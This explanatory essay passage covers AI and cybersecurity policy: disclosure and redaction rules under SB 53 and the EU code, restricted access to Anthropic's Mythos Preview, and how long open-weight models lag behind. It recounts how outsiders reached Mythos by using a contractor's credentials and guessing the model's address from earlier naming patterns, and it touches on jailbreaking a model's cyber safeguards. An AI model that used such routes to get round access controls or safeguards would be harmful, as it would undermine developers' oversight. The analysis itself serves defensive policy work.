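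Companies may also hesitate because the NSA uses unrepaired flaws for spying, and the order gave the agency's director a part in forming the clearinghouse. The order doesn't say whether the NSA may use flaws that companies submit for repair in this way. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle is based on a 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyber threats. The law protects companies from some lawsuits, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Mondaq advised them to look for contractual protection in case it did.

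### What developers may leave out

New laws require developers to publish safety documents, which can also reveal weaknesses. For instance, a detailed account of how a classifier works could help someone evade it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish information about how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer may remove passages where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

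California doesn't automatically receive the missing passages. Its Office of Emergency Services does get some information that the public doesn't, including reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the largest developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports and summaries. But the definition of an incident mostly requires that someone has already been harmed, so a developer could receive a report of a dangerous jailbreak and block it without telling the state.

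The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the regulator more information than it gives the public. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office its unredacted safety framework and a report on each covered model. The report leaves out only what national security law requires the company to withhold. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may cut anything from the summaries that would undermine its safety and security measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

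This resembles the compromise Zetter suggested for the TETRA radio ciphers, in which someone outside the manufacturers examines the secret ciphers on behalf of the people who depend on them. A regulator with the full text can notice that a company has cut an embarrassing test result and called it a security matter. California's five-year rule lets an investigator discover this too, but only after something has prompted an investigation.

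Neither set of rules gives developers a deadline for restoring passages they cut. This matters little for trade secrets, but it matters more for a passage about a weakness the developer has since repaired, because the main remaining use of that passage may be to show outsiders how well the safeguards worked.

### The Mythos guest list

Some restrictions apply to the model itself. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own products before others had a comparable tool. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, had been given access by June.

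Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they belonged to a private Discord channel. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials for the company's systems. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that the group had learned about those names from a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI.

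Hiding the model's address was security through obscurity, like hiding the file server in Patel's example, which anyone with a port scanner could find. The credentials should have been the real barrier. If the reports are right, they gave access to a model that the contractor's work did not involve and, according to Bloomberg's source, to other unreleased models too. Teixeira's network access also covered more than his work required.

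The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, perhaps to avoid attention. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Outsiders got in easily, but the incident provides little evidence of how much damage they could have done.

Giving more organisations access makes such intrusions more likely. If outsiders get into each organisation's account once in 100 years on average, then with 200 organisations there is a 63 percent chance of at least one intrusion within six months. However, Anthropic can revoke access to a model that runs on computers it controls. An intruder would keep whatever the model had already produced but could no longer use the model, whereas the thieves who copied EternalBlue had a permanent copy of the whole exploit.

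Need doesn't always decide who keeps access. The export order of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw newer models, but some early testers kept the preview. Constantin names two of them: Cisco, a network company, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access. It presumably had as strong a defensive reason to use the model as many American companies did, but the order concerned nationality.

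The June executive order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and help choose those partners. This could keep out a careless or hostile organisation, but it could also make a foreign hospital wait longer than an American one to find flaws in the software they both use.

OpenAI divides access within a single product. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Dividing access this way keeps the model's other uses open to everyone, but it makes the safeguards more important than they are for Mythos Preview, because any Astra customer can try to jailbreak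 the model, while an outsider needs somebody's credentials to reach Mythos Preview.

### A head start of four to seven months

Restricting access to a model does much less good when anyone can download an equally capable one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

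If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open model of similar ability could have become available to attackers between early August and early November. The advantage could end sooner if intruders stole the weights or a competitor released a comparable closed model with weak safeguards.

The estimated lag may differ from the lag in practice, because test scores may miss abilities that matter in a real attack and a large open model needs expensive hardware. The gap could also widen if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, or narrow if closed-model developers slowed down. Still, someone planning to restrict a model for two years would need to explain convincingly why this lag won't apply.

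Four to seven months is enough time for some repairs. If a maker takes 90 days to write a patch and owners take another 43 to install it, the repair takes 133 days, which is slightly more than four months but about 80 days less than seven.

Those figures describe one flaw in software whose maker starts work at once. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, and nearly seven months after the announcement, most of those Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch. Many of those reports were probably recent, and makers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. Even so, a head start protects people only from flaws that makers and owners repair before it ends. Anthropic could therefore probably gain more by paying engineers to write patches than by restricting the model for another month.
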